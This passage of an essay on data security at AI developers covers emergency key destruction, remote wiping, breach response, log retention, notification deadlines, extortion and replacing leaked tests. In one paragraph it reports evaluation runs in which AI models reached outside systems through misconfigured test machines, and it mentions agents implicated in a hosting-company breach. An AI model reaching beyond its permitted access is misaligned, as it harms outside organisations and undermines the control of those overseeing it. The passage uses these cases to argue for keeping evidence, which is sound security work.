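The list below is an invented example for the seizure of one site.

| Order | Material | Method | Recovery copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazardous tests | Destroy the site's copy of the master key | Encrypted, offline, at another site |
| 2 | Transcripts of hazardous tests | Destroy their master key everywhere | None, unless a published result or a legal hold requires one |
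| 3 | Training recipes and design documents | Destroy the site's copy of the master key | Encrypted, offline, at another site |
| 4 | Model weights | Destroy the site's keys, then cut the power to servers running the models | Two encrypted copies in different places |
| 5 | Laptops, paper and loose disks | Wipe or shred, if there is time | Whatever the normal backups contain |

The weights come fourth only because their servers take longer to shut down. If one switch cuts the power to all of those servers, the weights should move up the list. Staff also need a list of what to leave alone until the end, such as the access logs, the phones the team is using and the account system that checks approvals. The EP-3's crew had no such list. The whole plan should also be on paper in case the network is down.

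This list depends on the developer storing its keys on its own hardware, since a cloud provider's waiting period before deletion would leave the keys recoverable during a raid.

Triggers should be facts that people can observe, such as "strangers are in the server room and the guards can't remove them", because people may disagree about what counts as "a severe breach". Another trigger might be that an administrator has regained access twice after colleagues locked him out. Each trigger should be tied to particular lines of the list, because shredding paper won't stop a rogue administrator. The EP-3's squadron had precise triggers. The crew were to destroy everything before landing in hostile territory, but could let it sink with the aircraft in more than 6,000 feet of water. Those triggers didn't help crew members who didn't know where the aircraft would come down, so whoever is in charge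 has to keep everyone informed.

The Pueblo's crew might have started destroying material earlier if they had understood the warnings. NSA thought competent Korean linguists would have known 20 minutes before the first shots that patrol boats were moving to fire. A developer's guards and night staff similarly need to recognise a trigger and know whom to call without first asking a manager.

Anyone on duty should be able to disconnect a system or cut its power without approval, since both are reversible. Destroying keys should require approval from two people. If only two people may approve it and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering the phone within five minutes at night, both will answer 36 per cent of the time. If any two of five people may approve it, the chance that at least two will answer is 91 per cent. But more approvers give an attacker more people to deceive. If each has a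 5 per cent chance of being fooled and the chances are independent, the risk that an attacker fools at least two of them rises from 0.25 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

Approvers shouldn't all use the same kind of login on ordinary laptops, because an intruder may steal more than one, as happened at LiteLLM. Approval would be harder to fake if each approver used a separate hardware key and they also spoke by phone with people who know each other's voices. Software can now imitate voices convincingly, so they should also agree on a code word.

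The person in charge should coordinate the destruction and leave the physical work to others. On the EP-3, the officer who should have been coordinating swung the hatchet himself and lost track of what everyone else was doing. The leader should keep the list, hear a report from each person and record what they have destroyed. If nobody reports an item destroyed, the developer should assume it was captured and treat its contents as stolen.

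An emergency destruction plan should put people's safety before the destruction of data. The squadron's plan did this for its crew, and a company has even less right to ask a night guard to stay and erase keys while armed thieves are in the building. Someone at another site should be able to erase the keys remotely.

### Remote wiping and hardware that erases its own keys

The 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran led the State Department to take an interest in destroying files remotely. Its security office hoped computers would make it possible to destroy files quickly in a crisis and reconstruct them quickly afterwards. By 1991 the department had a system for diplomatic cables that let Washington destroy an embassy's files "in a flash" by sending an emergency signal, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

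A modern company can send a similar signal to a lost laptop, but the laptop has to receive it, and a thief who knows this will keep the laptop offline or remove the disk. The developer can reduce this weakness by storing part of the disk's encryption key on a server. The laptop fetches that part when it starts and erases it after, say, 12 hours out of contact. A stolen laptop then becomes unreadable within 12 hours of going offline, even if it never receives the signal, unless the thief has copied the key from its memory. However, an employee on a long flight with no connection may also lose access to the files until landing.

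A wipe command that can reach every laptop is also a serious danger, because an intruder who takes over the management system can use it to erase them all. The developer can limit the damage by letting one person wipe up to five laptops a day and requiring a second person for more.

Some hardware erases its keys without waiting for a signal. A hardware security module, the device described earlier that uses keys without releasing them, can have sensors that detect drilling, an opened case or an abnormal temperature, and it wipes its keys when a sensor detects one of these. At the highest of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for these modules, a device must detect an attempt to break in from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. A buyer should ask which level a device meets and check whether its certificate covers physical security at that level.

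These sensors protect only what is inside the device. If an ordinary server next to it has already received a data key, thieves can take that server instead. The developer can fit the rack door with a switch that cuts the server's power, but cleaners and repair technicians will sometimes set it off. Sensors are therefore best for hardware whose keys the developer can reload from somewhere safe.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

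False alarms will usually outnumber real ones, because emergencies are so rare. Suppose thieves raid a site once in 100 years, and the sensors falsely report a raid once a year. Then only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. A system that destroyed keys automatically would do 10 units of harm each time, or about 1,000 units for every 200 it prevented. A guard who checks a camera can rule out most of the false alarms. If half of the alarms he confirms are real, the chance of a real raid is far above the 6 per cent that justified destruction during a raid.

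An attacker might also trigger the plan deliberately. Criminals who want a ransom already try to stop their victims from recovering. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which one group infected a company and a second began working there about 70 minutes later. The second group later destroyed the backups and encrypted the company's servers. If the company had had a destruction plan that reached every copy, triggering it would have destroyed the backups for them.

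A rival may also want to trigger the destruction. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage other developers grows as AI systems take over more AI research, because losing even a few weeks at the wrong time could put a developer permanently behind. Someone who wanted to cause that delay could try to convince the two people who approve destruction that a theft was under way, without stealing anything.

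The main protection is a recovery copy that nobody can destroy by using the plan. It needs its own key and keyholders, and the people who can order destruction shouldn't be able to open or erase it. The EP-3's investigators recommended that, for each mission, an exact copy of every computer disk on board be kept on the ground. They could also have used those copies to work out what China had captured. They learned of some secret papers on board only when they got the aircraft back, and the laptops contained files from earlier missions that nobody had removed.

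Without a recovery copy, destruction may do more harm than the attacker would. In the raid example, destruction was worthwhile because it did only 10 units of harm. But suppose the keys protect the only copy of a model, and losing it would do 300 units of harm. That is more than the 160 units destruction could prevent, so destroying the keys wouldn't be justified even if the threat were certain to be real. Retraining could take months and might produce a different model.

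Some developers may have promised to preserve the weights of models they have released, perhaps so that researchers can study them later. A developer can keep such a promise and still destroy the keys at a threatened site, as long as the plan leaves at least one copy untouched and somebody checks from time to time that this copy can still be decrypted. The plan should list any preserved model by name so that nobody destroys its last key by mistake.

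A recovery copy can also be stolen, so it belongs in the inventory and needs the same deletion dates as the original. For the riskiest material, such as a model's full answers about biological weapons, it may be better to keep no recovery copy and rerun the tests if necessary.

### Drills

The investigators of the EP-3 incident recommended regular, timed drills that include a second, simultaneous emergency. Crews had practised with unrealistic scenarios and had not taken the drills seriously. An AI developer can make its drills more realistic without risking anything valuable. It can encrypt a harmless dataset with a key stored in the real hardware, then have the real approvers destroy that key with the commands they would use in a raid.

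Some drills should take place at night, without warning, and with a simulated failure. The organiser might declare the chat system down, forbid the first approver to answer, or announce halfway through that the shredder has jammed. The organiser should also time each step separately. If staff took 20 minutes to notice the emergency and 15 to approve the destruction, buying faster shredders would waste money because it would shorten neither delay.

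Each drill should end with two tests. First, someone who didn't take part tries to read the dataset from the affected site, using any copy they can find. If they succeed, the plan wouldn't stop a thief from reading it either. Then another person tries to restore the dataset from the recovery copy. If they can't, the developer would have permanently lost its real data in an emergency.

Staff should also test physical methods on old equipment, as the laboratory did after the EP-3 landing, because a drive that looks wrecked may still be readable. They should test the shredder with as much paper as they would have to destroy in an emergency, since the machine in Tehran broke down within minutes under such a load.

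A few successful drills don't prove much. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A developer that holds four drills a year would take five years to complete 20, and by then it will have replaced much of the hardware and many of the approvers. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes its key system, and remove approvers from the list on the day they leave.

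## What to do in the first hours of a breach

Deletion should usually be the last step in responding to a breach. In most breaches, the developer still controls its systems and doesn't need to destroy data urgently, but the intruder has already copied some of it. Deleting the original doesn't remove the intruder's copy, and may destroy the only record of what was taken.

### The order of actions

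This order suits most breaches at an AI developer:

1. Confirm that the alarm is real, because a colleague's overnight job can look like theft.
2. Cut the intruder's access to the data, because the loss grows while the copying continues.
3. Revoke every credential the intruder used or could have read, so that he can't return with another one.
4. Preserve the evidence, because a machine loses the contents of its memory when it restarts and old logs expire every day.
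5. Establish what the intruder reached, so that the developer can warn the right people.
6. Notify those people and the authorities.
7. Delete what nobody needs any more.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST and replaced a 2012 handbook. It lists what a response should achieve but doesn't prescribe an order of steps, because the details of how to respond now change too often for one fixed document. For practical steps, it refers readers to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) tell federal agencies to collect data, analyse it and contain the intruder. Agencies should start removing malware and rebuilding machines only after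 they have found every way the intruder could get back in and collected all the evidence.

The person on duty needs the authority to start the response. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy that names the roles allowed to disconnect or shut down equipment. CISA advises phoning the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, since the intruder may be reading their mail. The response team needs a separate communication channel for the same reason.

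### Cutting access first or watching first

Some official advice is to collect evidence before cutting off an intruder's access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, tells responders to save logs and other data first, then act without alerting the intruder. Its list of common mistakes includes resetting passwords pre-emptively and fixing machines before saving the data on them. Intruders who notice the response may hide their tracks, switch to other credentials or do more damage, such as by deploying ransomware.

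Whether to cut an intruder off at once or watch him first depends on how fast he is copying data. Suppose he is copying 450 test transcripts a minute. If the team cuts him off at once, there is a 30 per cent chance that it has missed a second way in, through which he would take another 60,000 transcripts. Watching him for an hour would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, which would save 12,000 transcripts on average, but he would copy 27,000 in the meantime, so the team should cut him off at once. If he were copying fewer than 200 a minute, or only looking around, watching him for the hour would be better.

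The developer can often avoid this choice. Disconnecting a machine from the network while leaving it switched on stops the copying and keeps its memory intact. Taking the data store offline for everyone may look like an ordinary fault to the intruder, which gives the team time to find his other credentials and revoke them all at the same time. Nelson and colleagues also mention diverting an intruder into a decoy system to study him, but they advise consulting lawyers first because he may break into something else during the delay.

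### What investigators lose when data disappears

A machine's memory holds its running programs, its open connections and sometimes its encryption keys. A disk image, or full copy of a disk, may contain malware and archives of data an intruder planned to steal. Logs record which account opened which file, and when. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy can destroy the contents of its memory and disk as thoroughly as a deliberate wipe, so responders have to keep engineers who want to get back to work from rebuilding too soon.

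A developer without evidence of what an intruder accessed has to assume that the intruder took everything within reach. It then has to warn people and replace tests even if the intruder never opened those people's data or saw those tests.

AI developers learned in summer 2026 how much can depend on old records. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without these records, perhaps nobody would have found out.

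This is a disadvantage of deleting transcripts. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1 per cent of the runs, the sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. A list of the outside addresses that each run contacted might have identified the six runs, but it wouldn't have shown what the models were trying to do. The developer may not have such a list if an outside company operates the test environments, as ComplexDiscovery reports Irregular did for Anthropic. Contracts with evaluators should therefore specify who keeps the logs and how quickly the developer can get them.

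Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used retained messages between AI agents to reconstruct the July 2026 breach of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, wants future investigators to also have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The developer should therefore preserve the exact model versions too.

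### Preserving evidence without creating a new target

Evidence from a breach is dangerous to keep. A disk image of an evaluation server may contain every hazardous test stored there, including deleted files that the computer hasn't yet overwritten. The developer can reduce this danger with four measures.

The developer should keep logs apart from the content they describe. A useful entry gives the time, the account, the action, the number of bytes and a random identifier for the file. It can leave out the file's name, the text of searches and the text of transcripts. The data store should send each entry at once to a separate system that the store's administrators can't alter, so that an intruder who gains control of the store can't erase the record of what he did before taking control.

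The second is to encrypt each forensic image with a new key that no single person can use. CISA wants access to the storage limited to incident responders and every piece of evidence logged in detail. If a store holds thousands of hazardous files, the team may be able to image only the system disk and record a hash of each file on the data disk. The team can later use the hashes to confirm that a leaked file came from the store, provided the file hasn't been altered. A court case may require the files themselves, so lawyers should approve this shortcut.

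The third is to hash the image as soon as it is complete and give the hash to someone outside the company, such as a law firm, as with the sealed archive described earlier. The hash can't prove that the image was accurate to begin with, so the team should also record who made the image, when and with what tool.

Finally, when the team creates a forensic image, it should set a date, perhaps six months later, and name two people who will decide then whether to destroy it. Before destroying it, they need to check that the investigation has ended, that no regulator is waiting for answers and that no legal hold applies. Keeping the image longer requires a reason and a new date, like any other extension.

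Memory images need particular care because they can undo cryptographic erasure. Suppose the team images a server's memory in March while the server is using the key to a dataset. In June, the developer destroys its copies of the key to erase the dataset. Anyone who opens the March image may still be able to find the key and read the data, so the image belongs in the inventory of keys as well as the inventory of data.

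### How long to keep security logs

Access logs should go back further than an intruder could plausibly have gone undetected, but official advice on how long to keep them varies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends at least a year. The US government recently shortened its requirement for federal agencies in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), issued by OMB, the White House budget office. According to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, whereas the previous rule required 30 months in total. Elastic, which sells log-search software, cites high storage costs among the problems with the old rule.

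The OMB memo on logging doesn't bind private developers, but two of its requirements would suit them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies must be able to combine logs from many sources to map an attack, and that the rule covers systems that suppliers run for them. A developer whose logs are in twelve formats at five suppliers may have all the evidence but be unable to use it in the first hours of a breach.

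Whether a year is enough depends on the intruder. The median dwell time of 14 days mentioned earlier covers all intruders, but Mandiant distinguishes criminals who want quick results from spies and insiders who try to stay hidden as long as possible. The table compares that median with an invented one of 120 days for patient intruders. It assumes that a team has the same chance of finding an intruder on each day the intruder is inside.

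| Logs kept for | Logs reach back to the entry, median 14 days | Logs reach back to the entry, median 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77 per cent of cases | 16 per cent |
| 90 days | 99 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 6 months | Over 99 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 1 year | Over 99 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 2 years | Over 99 per cent | 99 per cent |

Keeping access logs for ninety days is enough for breaches by ordinary criminals, but an AI developer has secrets that spies want, which supports keeping the logs for the two years suggested earlier. The developer can keep the last six months ready to search and the rest in cheaper storage. Five million entries a day at 300 bytes each come to about 1.1 terabytes over two years, which costs little to store. Logs with names or network addresses are personal data, so the GDPR's storage limit applies to them.

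The team should also stop the automatic deletion of logs as soon as it confirms a breach. If the intruder arrived 729 days ago and the developer keeps logs for 730 days, the record of how they got in will disappear within about a day.

### Notification deadlines

Nelson and colleagues describe breach notification as an evolving topic, so lawyers should check the deadlines at least once a year. The table lists the main deadlines for a developer with users in the EU and the US.

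| Rule | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, high risk to people | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| EU NIS2 directive | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU code of practice for advanced models | The EU's AI Office | Normally 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model |
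| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors | 4 business days after deciding that the breach is material |
| California and New York breach laws | Residents affected | 30 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days for a critical safety incident |

Several of these reporting duties have conditions. The GDPR doesn't require a report to the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so the developer needs to check which version is in force. NIS2 applies to a developer that counts as, for example, a cloud or data centre provider. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule applies to companies with publicly traded shares. The state breach laws cover listed kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers,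 and there is no general federal equivalent. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, but an imminent danger to life shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

Under the GDPR, a developer that handles data for a business customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay, and the contract may set a deadline in hours. The customer then has its own duty to notify the data protection authority.

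Good records can reduce the number of people the developer has to warn. If the thief took only encrypted data and never had the key, the GDPR generally doesn't require the developer to tell the people concerned. The key service's log is the best evidence that the thief never had the key, and a developer that has deleted the log will struggle to prove it.

### An intruder in the evaluation store

In this invented example, the evaluation store holds the 643,000 transcripts that accumulate under the 90-day limit discussed earlier. It also holds three hazardous tests and the bank details of 4,000 outside question writers, some of them in the EU. At 2:10 on a Monday morning, unusual reading by one engineer's account triggers an alarm.

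| Time | What the team knows | Decision | Alternative rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:10 | The account has read 9,000 transcripts in 20 minutes | Phone the engineer | Email her, which could warn the intruder |
| Mon 02:25 | She was asleep and has no job running | Declare a breach, take the store offline and disconnect her machine with the power on | Watch for an hour while 27,000 more transcripts leave |
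| Mon 02:45 | The account created a second token last week, and her machine held 12 other credentials | Revoke all of them together | Reset only her password |
| Mon 03:15 | The machine's memory is intact | Stop log deletion, then copy the memory and the disk | Rebuild the machine so that she can work in the morning |
| Mon 05:00 | The images are complete | Encrypt them and send their hashes to the law firm | Put them on the team drive for convenience |
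| Mon 08:00 | The intruder arrived 11 days ago and opened 40,000 transcripts, one hazardous test and 310 writers' bank details | Search every other store for the same accounts and addresses | Assume that the theft began that night |
| Mon 14:00 | The other stores show no sign of him | Reopen the store to the few researchers who need it, with new credentials | Restore everyone's old access |
| Tue 02:00 | The cause is still unclear | Draft the notices from the known facts | Wait for a complete explanation |
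| Wed 10:00 | The facts have not changed | Notify the data protection authority and warn the 310 writers | Wait for the final report |
| Thu 10:00 | Some transcripts passed their 90-day limit during the pause | Delete the expired ones that the intruder never opened, if no legal hold covers them | Empty the whole store to be safe |

The response at 02:25 took five minutes, so the intruder read only 18,000 transcripts that night, about 3 per cent of the store. At that rate he would have needed about 24 hours to read all of it. If the developer had waited until people arrived for work, he would have read well over 100,000 more transcripts.

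The GDPR's 72-hour notification period arguably started at 08:00 on Monday, when the team learned that the intruder had reached personal data. Counting from 02:25 that day is safer and gives a deadline of 02:25 on Thursday. The authority accepts information in stages, so the developer can report the cause later.

Without the access log, the developer would have had to treat all three tests as stolen and warn all 4,000 writers. But the log may be incomplete, because an intruder who controlled the server itself could have copied the disk without opening files in the normal way. The team can check the log against the amount of data that left the network. The 40,000 transcripts come to 800 megabytes, and network records show that 900 megabytes left. Compression could hide a larger theft, but the whole store would have been about 2.6 gigabytes even at a fifth of its normal size, so the intruder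 can't have taken everything. He could still have taken the other 3,690 writers' bank details, which would fit in about a megabyte. If the memory image shows that he controlled the server, the developer should warn all 4,000 writers.

On Thursday the team also schedules a review of the remaining evidence. It keeps a sealed copy of the transcripts he opened, because investigators may need to know exactly what he has. The two named people will review that copy and the images in six months.

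## What remains possible after data has been copied

Once a thief has a readable copy, deleting the original can only prevent later thefts of it. That is the most Notion could hope for when it deleted its data at Fireworks. The developer can't prove that every copy is gone, because it can't search computers it doesn't control or doesn't know about.

A small accident shows how easily the owner of a file can lose control of it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how AI models recommend software packages that don't exist. Criminals can register the invented names and publish malware under them, so a list of the names is dangerous. On 30 April 2026, the researchers put their list in a public repository by mistake. A copy also went into an open archive, where people downloaded it 20 times.

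The researchers noticed on 23 July. On 26 July, somebody made a public copy of the repository, and that copy still contains the list. The researchers removed the folder from the current version in August, but it stayed in the repository's history until 7 November. If they had cleared the history on the day they noticed, they would have kept the list out of the public copy, but they couldn't have recalled the earlier downloads. They now treat the list as having been public since 30 April.

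### Why a promise to delete proves little

Thieves who demand money for stolen data usually promise to delete it after payment. LockBit, a criminal group, made many such promises before police from several countries took over its systems in February 2024. The UK's National Crime Agency found that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid. Victims could not check whether LockBit had deleted their data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recalls that many advisers had recommended paying because the group seemed to have a financial interest in keeping its word.

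PowerSchool, which supplies software to schools, discovered a breach in December 2024 and paid the thief. The stolen data covered more than 60 million pupils and nine million teachers, according to The Record. The thief provided a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the company told its clients it had observed the deletion and expected the data to spread no further. In May 2025, someone began demanding money from individual school districts, using samples that matched the stolen data.

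The video could not have proved that no copy of the data remained, because a thief with a second copy can film the deletion of the first. If thieves would send a video whether or not they had kept a copy, a victim who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a second copy should still think so after watching it. A victim who pays for a decryption key, by contrast, can immediately test whether it works.

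Several people may also have copies. Extortion groups often divide the work among software makers, operators, affiliates and brokers, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report by Coveware's parent company, Veeam. If four people have a copy and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of deleting it, the chance that all four delete it is 41 per cent.

Even a thief who intends to keep a promise to delete stolen data may be unable to, because someone else may have a copy. In June 2026 a group called Icarus used a credential from 2022 to steal customer data from Klue, which sells software to sales teams. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that Klue relayed Icarus's assurance that it was deleting the data, but that a second group was already threatening customers with the same data. Veeam cites reports that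 Icarus may itself have been hacked. Cyber Daily reports that Icarus asked Klue to tell customers not to pay the "other party", and that the news site TechCrunch could not confirm that Klue had paid anyone.

Fewer victims now pay for such promises. In the second quarter of 2026, 19 per cent of the victims Coveware dealt with paid, including 15 per cent of those whose data was stolen but whose files were not encrypted. Both figures were record lows. Veeam acknowledges that they come from Coveware's own cases, which are not a representative sample. IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?* cites a survey in which 54 per cent of organisations had paid a ransom in the past year, so the true rate is uncertain.

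The same article contains the best evidence in favour of paying. Joe Hoosech, who handles incidents for the insurer Cowbell, estimates that 75 to 80 per cent of organisations that pay get their files decrypted and see no leak. He thinks some criminal groups want to protect their reputation. But the absence of a leak doesn't show that the thief deleted the data. Some victims who paid LockBit may have believed that paying had worked until police found their data on the group's servers.

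Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk of publication in the short or medium term. A delay of several months could help a developer that needs time to replace a test, but it would not help against a spy or rival who wants to use a training recipe quietly and never asks for money. A developer that pays should still revoke the credentials, replace the tests and warn the people affected, as if the thief had kept everything.

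Paying may also prolong contact with the attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a gang that threatens executives and their families. An expert on the gang warns that any reply beyond a refusal to pay encourages more harassment.

### Takedowns and court orders

When copies appear on public websites, the developer can ask the sites to remove them. Anthropic had to do this in spring 2026, after a faulty release exposed about 512,000 lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that people copied the code across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and said that the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

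Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copies without first going to court. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* requires owners to investigate and list each fork, which is a user's copy of a repository. But in this case GitHub disabled a whole network of more than 8,100 repositories because Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright as much as the original, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

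Many of those repositories were legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. The final request therefore excluded nearly 99 per cent of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. *Inside Claude Code* reports that more than 40,000 forks were made before Anthropic removed the release. If all of them contained the leaked code, the final request covered about one in 400.

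A developer called Sigrid Jin had already got around the notices by using OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. About 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the rewritten version, which was still online on 30 April. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that the notices reached direct copies but not rewritten ones, and that exposure on this scale is "effectively irreversible".

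Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the ideas in it. It may not protect even the writing if an AI model wrote most of the code, as one did for Claude Code. No court has yet compared Jin's version with the original. The legal answer hardly matters for an algorithmic insight, because a competitor can learn the method from either version.

None of these accounts includes a count of surviving copies, so the notices' effect on the spread is unknown. They probably made the exact code harder for a casual searcher to find, but they did not remove copies people had downloaded privately. A notice also confirms that the material is genuine, and GitHub publishes the notices it receives. If a hazardous test leaks, the developer should contact the site privately and identify the file by its location or hash, without describing its contents.

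Injunctions, court orders forbidding people to use or publish material, work best against people a court can find and punish. A former employee who takes a training recipe to a rival has a job and savings to lose, and the rival has a business to protect. Anonymous criminals have less reason to obey. In July 2025 the airline Qantas obtained an injunction in Australia against the use or publication of stolen customer data, but criminals published the data in October. The order could still discourage law-abiding companies and newspapers from using the data.

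### What can still lose its value

The developer can't recall a stolen copy, but it may be able to make the copy less useful. The table ranks five kinds of material by how far this is possible.

| Material | What the developer can still do | What remains useful to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Revoke them | Data already taken with them |
| Hidden test questions | Retire and replace them | Any hazardous content |
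| Personal data | Warn people and help them to change account details | Birth dates, medical facts and private messages |
| Algorithmic insights | Develop better methods | The old method, for weeks or for years |
| Hazardous knowledge | Alert whoever controls the materials needed to use it | All of the knowledge |

People can change only some of their personal data after it is stolen. A customer can get a new bank account number but not a new date of birth. In February 2026, thieves stole data on more than 6 million customers of Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. IO+'s *Odido doesn't pay, hackers start publishing stolen data* (2026) reports that Odido offered those customers two years of security software, which does little about exposed birth dates or notes on their personal circumstances.

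IO+ also reports 590 confirmed cases of identity fraud connected to the breach. That is fewer than one in 10,000 customers, but the count covers less than three weeks and ends on the day the thieves began publishing the data. Later harm may be much harder to count. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Support for Navigating the PowerSchool Breach* says that children whose data was stolen from PowerSchool may not discover a fraud for years. Warning people about a breach can still help them recognise a suspicious letter or phone call.

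Algorithmic insights lose value mainly because the field develops better methods. If algorithmic progress keeps halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a complete training recipe stolen today will need about eight times as much computing power as the best recipe two years from now. A thief still benefits in the meantime, and can combine the stolen method with later improvements. The developer could publish the insight so that the thief has no advantage over other rivals, but the developer would lose its own advantage too.

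Hazardous knowledge may never go out of date, because a method for making a pathogen more dangerous will work as well in ten years as it does now. The developer can tell the authorities which materials and equipment appear in a stolen test, so that suppliers can watch for suspicious orders. This makes an attack harder, although the thief still has the information.

Some hazardous lists are easier to neutralise. The researchers with the leaked package names told PyPI's security team about the exposure. If PyPI refuses to register the names, attackers can't use the Python part of the list to spread malware there, however many copies exist. A software company can also fix a flaw that a stolen cyberattack test describes, although customers who don't install the fix remain vulnerable.

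### Replacing a leaked test of 500 questions

In an invented example, an intruder copies a hidden test of 500 questions. An expert takes three hours to write each question, and two others spend an hour each checking it. At $150 an hour, each draft question costs $750. If one draft in five is unusable, the developer needs 625 drafts to get 500 questions. Replacing the test therefore costs $468,750 and takes 3,125 hours, or almost 16 weeks for ten experts who each work 20 hours a week.

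The developer also can no longer easily compare new results with earlier ones. If a model scored 60 per cent on the old test, chance alone could easily give it anything from 54 to 66 per cent on the new one, even if the new questions come from the same pool and are no harder on average. The next model might therefore score six points higher without being any better.

The developer can compare scores across the two tests by giving the new one to several models it trained before the leak. Suppose five of them score 4 points lower on average than they did on the old test, with gaps from 1 to 7 points. A later model that scores 66 per cent on the new test would probably have scored between 67 and 73 per cent on the old one. This works only if the developer has kept the earlier models and can run them with the same settings.

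The retired questions can still help detect whether a later model was trained on them. If earlier models scored about 4 points lower on the new test than on the leaked one, and a later model scores 20 points lower, the leaked questions were probably in its training data.

Access logs can make replacing the questions much cheaper. If the logs reliably show that the intruder opened only 120 questions, the developer needs 150 new drafts, which cost $112,500. The developer can still use the other 380 questions to compare new models with earlier ones, provided it kept the scores for each question and not just the totals. Storing the test in several parts with separate permissions makes a partial loss more likely than a complete one.

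The developer could also write a reserve of 100 questions in advance and store it offline, which would cost $93,750 on the same assumptions. The reserve could reveal a large jump in a dangerous ability during the 16 weeks without a full test, but it couldn't reliably distinguish close scores because a score from 100 questions is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The developer doesn't always need to replace all the leaked questions right away. It can search its own training data for them and remove them, which keeps exact copies out of its next model's training but not paraphrases. It can't do this for other companies' models.

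If the stolen test contained hazardous questions, replacing it lets the developer measure models again, but whoever stole it still has the hazardous knowledge. The replacement also creates another 500 hazardous questions that somebody could steal, so the developer should consider whether 200 would be enough before commissioning them.

### Stricter limits for what cannot be devalued

The developer should put the strictest limits on material that would stay dangerous after a theft. In the harm formula from the first section, it should therefore use the value of v that remains after the best possible response. The stolen credential file in that section started at 200 units of harm, but quick revocation reduced this to 10. If a stolen hazardous test would do 100 units of harm and the developer could do nothing to reduce it, then despite its lower initial harm, the test deserves ten times as much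 effort as the credentials to prevent its theft.

That comparison assumes that somebody notices the theft. If an intruder uses the credentials undetected for a month, most of the 200 units of harm may already have happened. The developer should therefore rely on revocation only as far as it can rely on its detection. The ranking also does not measure how important the data is. For example, a leaked canteen menu cannot be recalled, but it needs no protection.

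Researchers can object that the rule restricts the material they need most. Safety teams use hazardous tests to find out whether a new model is dangerous, and engineers consult design documents to fix a failing training run. If this material is deleted or made very awkward to use, the developer may release a dangerous model that a test would have identified.

Strict limits can, however, mean keeping fewer copies and narrowing access instead of deleting data. The redesigned test harness described earlier kept the test available while reducing its permanent locations from 23 to three. Such controls still take time. If they take two hours a week from each of 20 researchers, the developer loses the equivalent of one full-time researcher, or about $300,000 a year at $150 an hour. If they cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 1 per cent, they are worth the expense only if a theft would do more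 than $7.5 million of harm. Theft of a test that could help someone build a biological weapon may well do that much harm, whereas theft of a minor improvement in training speed probably won't.

People's memories are a harder problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees may give insights away in indiscreet conversations or, by accident, in conference talks. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an insight leaks through people and an independent 10 per cent chance that it leaks through files, the combined chance is 19 per cent. Perfect control of the files would still leave 10 per cent. For an idea that fits in one sentence and that sixty engineers already know, strict rules about documents may annoy the engineers and do little to prevent a leak.

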